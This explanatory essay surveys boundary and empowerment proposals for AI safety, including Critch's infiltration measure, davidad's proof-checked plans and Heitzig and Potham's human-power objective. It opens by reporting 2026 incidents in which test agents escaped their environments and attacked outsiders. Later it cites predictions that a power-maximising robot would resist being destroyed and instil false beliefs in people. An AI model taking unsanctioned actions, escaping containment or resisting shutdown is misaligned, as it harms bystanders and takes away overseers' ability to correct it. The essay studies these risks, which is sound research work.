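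In the summer of 2026, AI agents twice took unauthorised action against outsiders while working on tasks people had set them. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. One agent worked out what another was probably doing, judged it malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage readers quoted in an online discussion of the report.

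The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident later that month. AISI (2026) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

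Breaking into a computer was a normal part of these tests. The actions were wrong because of whose computers the agents chose, and the agents need not have borne the owners any ill will. This is a small-scale version of the people-as-material argument, with property in place of bodies. It happened without an open-ended goal or superhuman ability, so the behaviour the argument describes can begin without either.

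The incidents are weak evidence about how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Over 90% of AISI's runs involved no such action, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* says the institute was using versions of the models that were not on public sale. The incidents also don't show where the behaviour came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to have access to the models and their training data, and suggests removing parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

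These agents were not well aligned, so we cannot infer from their conduct what a well-aligned agent would do. A system that better understood its developers' wishes would know they did not want it to attack strangers, and the agent that refused to join in shows that a current model can sometimes recognise this. But a kinder goal would not be enough to make an agent refuse. An agent searching for a cancer treatment could find a stranger's computers just as useful as an agent trying to pass a test would, and it would find taking them easier to justify.

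## Defining human boundaries for an AI system

Some researchers want to give AI systems a general rule against crossing the boundary between a person and their surroundings. For example, an agent that could never use a computer without its owner's consent would not have to weigh a cancer cure against a stranger's property. The rule would only have to separate plans that cross someone's boundary from plans that don't, without defining what makes a life go well or which of two futures is better. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, has called "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" his favourite target for a powerful AI. In a comment quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), he describes it as much less ambitious than "human values".

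### Critch's definition

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to make the idea exact in a sequence of essays that he began in 2022. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he divides the state of the whole world at each moment into four parts:

- V is the interior, which he calls the viscera. A person's interior includes their organs and thoughts.
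- A is the active part of the boundary, which the interior mostly controls, such as speech and movement.
- P is the passive part of the boundary, which the environment mostly controls, such as the light that reaches the eyes.
- E is the environment, meaning everything else.

If the boundary is perfect, the environment and the interior can affect each other only through it. Statisticians call such a barrier a Markov blanket. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leaks in each direction:

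Infiltration = Agg I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Agg I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

I is conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much one thing helps predict another for an observer who already knows everything to the right of the vertical bar. Agg combines the results for all time steps, for example by averaging them.

Suppose an observer knows everything about a person's interior and boundary. Infiltration is how much better the observer could predict the person's next thoughts and actions by also learning the state of the environment. Exfiltration measures influence in the other direction, and is high if the person's thoughts affect the outside world without passing through their words or actions, as they would if somebody could read their mind.

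Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that keep it going. He describes its behaviour with a decision rule that gives the probabilities of the next V and A based on the current V, A and P. The rule ignores E, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. The system's choices must also keep the rule accurate in future, so it can't, for example, step off a cliff. And the environment must stay hospitable enough for the system to survive.

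*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) turns this into a safety rule by counting any infiltration into a human as a violation. Critch himself allows for consent. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex crosses Bailey's boundary but does not violate it, as long as Bailey's own decision rule led it to open up.

### A letter and a drugged cup of tea

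Suppose a sender tosses a coin to decide whether a letter will advise Ana to accept a job or refuse it. Ana chooses to read the letter and then makes up her mind. The words have reached her eyes, so P already contains them. An observer who knows P learns nothing more about her next thoughts by looking at the letter, so infiltration is 0 bits.

Now suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to put a sedative in Ana's tea, which looks and tastes the same either way. The drug always makes her drowsy, and without it she stays awake. An observer who knows everything she perceives can't predict whether she will become drowsy unless they also know what is in the cup, so infiltration is 1 bit. If the drug works only 90% of the time, and Ana has a 10% chance of becoming drowsy without it, infiltration falls to 0.53 bits.

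So the formula distinguishes the two cases only if P contains just what Ana can perceive. Critch's variables describe the world in full physical detail, and a swallowed drug touches the mouth and stomach. If the mouth and stomach belong to the boundary, P also contains the drug, and infiltration is 0 bits, the same as for the letter.

The result also depends on how likely the drugging was. If the chance is 1% instead of 50%, infiltration is only 0.08 bits. If the culprit always drugs the tea, infiltration is zero, because the observer learns nothing from the cup. A definition based on what would happen if someone removed the drug would avoid this problem. It would also need a measure of harm, since a lethal poison can produce the same 1 bit as a mild sedative.

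A system that enforced the rule would have to find people's boundaries before it could protect them. *Formalizing «Boundaries»* suggests using algorithms that infer causes and effects from data. A person's boundary changes as they move, breathe and eat, so the system could not mark it just once. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad says that Critch's mathematics relies on a single clock for the whole world, which he considers clearly inadequate.

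### Boundaries as a basis for bargaining

Critch wants to treat boundaries as more basic than preferences. An observer usually has to infer from someone's behaviour what they want, whereas two observers can in principle find the same boundary by measuring the flow of information. Critch therefore expects very different kinds of agents to agree more easily on respecting boundaries than on most other values. He calls this speculation, although he thinks there is a theorem to prove. As a precedent, he cites the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics that tells scientists to respect the autonomy of the people they study.

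The claim is weaker than it looks because the measurement depends on which histories the observers consider likely. To tell whether a boundary crossing is a violation, an observer also has to know whether the person agreed to it, so the definition still depends on preferences.

Every negotiation has a fallback point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Standard bargaining theory takes this point as given. Critch argues that boundaries can determine it, with each side leaving the other alone if the talks fail.

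Suppose two neighbours can earn $100 together and nothing separately. A standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains over the fallback, which is what each gets if they don't agree. This gives them $50 each. But if one neighbour can threaten to do $40 of damage to the other's barn at no cost to himself, the other's fallback drops to −$40 and the neighbour making the threat gets $70. If the fallback is instead defined as both neighbours respecting the property boundary, the threat is excluded and the split is equal again.

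Like other norms that grew out of mutual need, this one protects only those who have something to bargain with. If the stronger neighbour could earn the $100 alone, he would lose nothing by ignoring the fence. An AI system that needed nothing from people would respect their boundaries only if it cared about them for their own sake or if somebody imposed the rule on it.

### Checking plans before anyone uses them

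davidad's approach is to impose the rule from outside. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he proposes to keep a superintelligent system in a secure computing environment and take nothing from it but plans. The process would run roughly like this:

1. People, with help from AI systems no smarter than they are, write a formal model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what must not happen. Part of the specification is that no plan may violate the natural boundaries of humans.
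2. The powerful system searches for a plan to carry out a limited task, such as supplying clean water.
3. It must also produce a proof that the plan meets the specification in the model, at least with a high enough probability. A separate program, which engineers have themselves proved correct, checks the proof.
4. People carry out only plans that pass, and each plan ends after a set time so that they can change course.

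This process does not require the system to be kind. davidad says it can work "without humans ever being terminally valued by AI systems", which would make the dispute over whether an AI would be nice to people much less important.

davidad adds several limits on the search. The system gets no credit for raising its probability of success above a cap, such as 98%, because more power can nearly always make success a little more certain. It loses points if the world departs from what would have happened without powerful AI. The model also deliberately leaves people's decisions uncertain, so that the system cannot prevent such departures by controlling people. He expects the system's best remaining strategy to be to leave people alone.

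A commenter doubted that anyone could check a model with so many possible states. davidad replied that a simplified model can still give valid limits on the probability of disaster, though they may be too loose to justify using the plan. The plan would then not be released, wasting effort but causing no catastrophe. He does not expect existing checking methods to scale well, and thinks building the framework for such models is the hard part.

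People would also have to agree on the specification. davidad suggests Nash bargaining, with a fallback in which a randomly chosen person decides everything. Another commenter objected that this rewards cruelty. If one person in 1,000 would use the AI to torment everyone else, and each victim counts this as a loss of 1,000,000, each victim's expected loss under the fallback is 1,000. They would concede a great deal to the fanatics to avoid it. A fallback that respected boundaries would remove this threat too.

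### Hard cases

A rule against ever crossing people's boundaries would forbid a surgeon from removing a tumour, because the surgeon has to cut through the patient's skin. davidad therefore wants what he calls boundary protocols, which would let people agree to open their boundaries. He attributes the idea to Critch and says he doesn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics. Consent is easy to handle when the patient is alert and well informed, but a patient left unconscious by a road accident can't agree, and the surgeon has to guess what they would have wanted. A rule meant to avoid specifying people's preferences would then depend on hypothetical ones.

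Persuasion is harder because it uses the ordinary route into the mind. A con artist's letter reaches Ana's eyes just as an honest one does, so it also has zero infiltration. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries»* pointed out that it is little comfort that an attacker can reach your mind only through your senses. The commenter thought the only responsible defence against a superintelligent manipulator might be to take in no information for a very long time.

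Wei Dai raised a similar objection to davidad's plan. An AI could use persuasive messages to make everyone effectively insane, and it is hard to describe this outcome formally without first settling which arguments mislead people. davidad answered that his system would never argue with people about values. It would only try to prove that a plan meets the specification, and its model would lack the detailed knowledge of human psychology needed to design propaganda. He accepts that somebody could deliberately add this knowledge. Wei Dai replied that any useful plan affects people in countless small ways, and asked how the system could allow these effects but exclude propaganda. The question is hardest to answer for tasks such as controlling an epidemic, where a good plan depends on predicting how people will respond.

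Pollution raises the question of how much counts as crossing a boundary. Everyone's breath slightly changes the air in other people's lungs, so a limit of zero would forbid breathing near other people. A higher limit for each act allows harm to accumulate. If 10,000 factories each emit a hundredth of the permitted dose, the people living nearby receive 100 times the limit. davidad agrees that designers would probably have to specify clean air and clean water separately.

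An AI could also do great harm by withdrawing help. A commenter on the compilation imagines AI systems that automate the whole economy, wait until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stop maintaining it. Everyone dies, even though nothing has crossed anyone's skin. The compilation's author replied that breaking an agreement to support people would be a kind of theft, but this protects people only if there was an agreement. Critch's requirement that the environment stay hospitable addresses the problem more directly, but as a rule for AI it would require systems to provide for people as well as leave them alone.

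The rule does not protect against harm that starts inside the body. According to an explanation of davidad's plan quoted in the compilation, a system that preserved boundaries could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer.

Boundaries can also conflict. The same commenter argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right, even though it would have violated his boundary. An AI that was only forbidden to cross boundaries would not intervene in such a case, but one instructed to defend them would. The compilation's author considered minimising the total number of violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. Minimising violations would also require the system to rank outcomes, which the boundary rule was meant to avoid.

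Physics cannot settle some of these questions. A reader of the 2024 discussion asked when a foetus gets its own boundary and whether euthanasia always violates one. The reader also noted that property rights and a town's powers depend on law and custom, and suggested that AI systems could follow the boundaries local law already protects. This would be practical, but it would also carry over any injustice in the law.

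### Whether a system would exploit the rule

Infiltration is a proxy for harm and disrespect, but the letter from a con artist shows that one can occur without the other. A system that aimed to minimise infiltration might keep people in sealed rooms to protect them from viruses, pollution and other people. The proposals mostly avoid this by using boundaries to constrain plans, so a plan scores no higher for reducing infiltration beyond what the constraint requires.

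If the system is pursuing some other goal, a limit still faces the nearest-unblocked-neighbour problem, in which the system turns to the most similar strategy that the limit doesn't rule out. Persuasion and withdrawing help are two obvious gaps, because a system could gain a great deal from either without any infiltration.

Requiring a proof improves on testing. Random tests can miss the one railway setting in a million that causes a crash, whereas a valid proof covers every case in the model. The proof does not cover anything the model leaves out, however. If the model's builders did not know that a pesticide can pass through skin, the system could correctly prove that its plan crosses no boundaries even though the plan would poison people. A stronger search is also more likely to find plans that rely on such mistakes. davidad's time limits and restricted tasks help by reducing what the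 system can gain from these mistakes.

### Protecting people's power to choose

Another approach is to have an AI system preserve or increase people's ability to get what they might want. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined *empowerment* in 2005 as the greatest amount of information that a person's actions can carry into the future state of the world:

Empowerment = max I(a ; s′)

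Here, a is the action, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Someone who can walk into any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, while a prisoner who stays in the same cell whatever they do has zero bits.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on goals instead. For every goal a person might have, the system estimates the probability C that they would achieve it, allowing for human mistakes. It then adds up the squares and takes a logarithm:

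Power = log₂ Σ C²

A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, gives 0 bits because squaring penalises unreliable options. The system needs a list of goals that people might have, but it does not have to work out which ones they actually have.

Heitzig and Potham tested this in a small simulated grid with one robot and one human, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal for the human. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without the robot knowing the human's goal, though only in a very simple world.

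With more than one person, the system has to decide whose power matters most. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a formula from a list of fairness conditions:

Total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person)

The larger ξ is, the more the formula favours people with little power. At ξ = 1, if someone loses their last choice between two options, which is 1 bit of power, no gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit can make up for it. Gains to a larger group still can. If three people have 1 bit each, total power rises when one loses everything and the other two end up with more than 2 bits each. ξ would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last choice against any gains to eight billion others who start with 1 bit each. A boundary rule protects that choice without any such calculation.

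Heitzig and Potham predict that a robot with this objective would ask for confirmation before acting. In one of their models, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot does best by asking once. If the robot doesn't ask, the person's chance of getting what they want, slightly discounted for delay, is 89%. Asking once raises it to 96%, and asking again lowers it a little because of the extra delay.

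Other predictions are less welcome. The robot would usually let people pause it but would often prevent them from destroying it, since they would lose its help permanently. It might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. It might also gain more power than the people it served, for example by making discoveries only it could understand. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such behaviour is undesirable when it raises total human power. But preventing shutdown is dangerous if the robot's estimate of human power is wrong, because people may then have no way to correct it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, so they have the robot favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the one with the highest score. They also call for independent researchers to look for failures.

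Empowerment handles some cases better than boundaries do. A system that stopped maintaining the economy would greatly reduce people's power, so an empowerment objective would penalise this. But people sometimes want to give up options. Someone who enters a monastery for life loses many possible futures, and a system that maximised people's power would have a reason to discourage them. A boundary rule would leave the decision to them.

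An assistant that empowers only its user can harm other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) identified 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned less. A company may therefore have to sell a less useful assistant to protect people who aren't its customers.

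Critch's infiltration measure could also miss this kind of harm. If an assistant clears its user's path by pushing boxes in front of a neighbour's door, the neighbour can't get out. But they can see what has happened, and nothing has reached their interior except through their senses.
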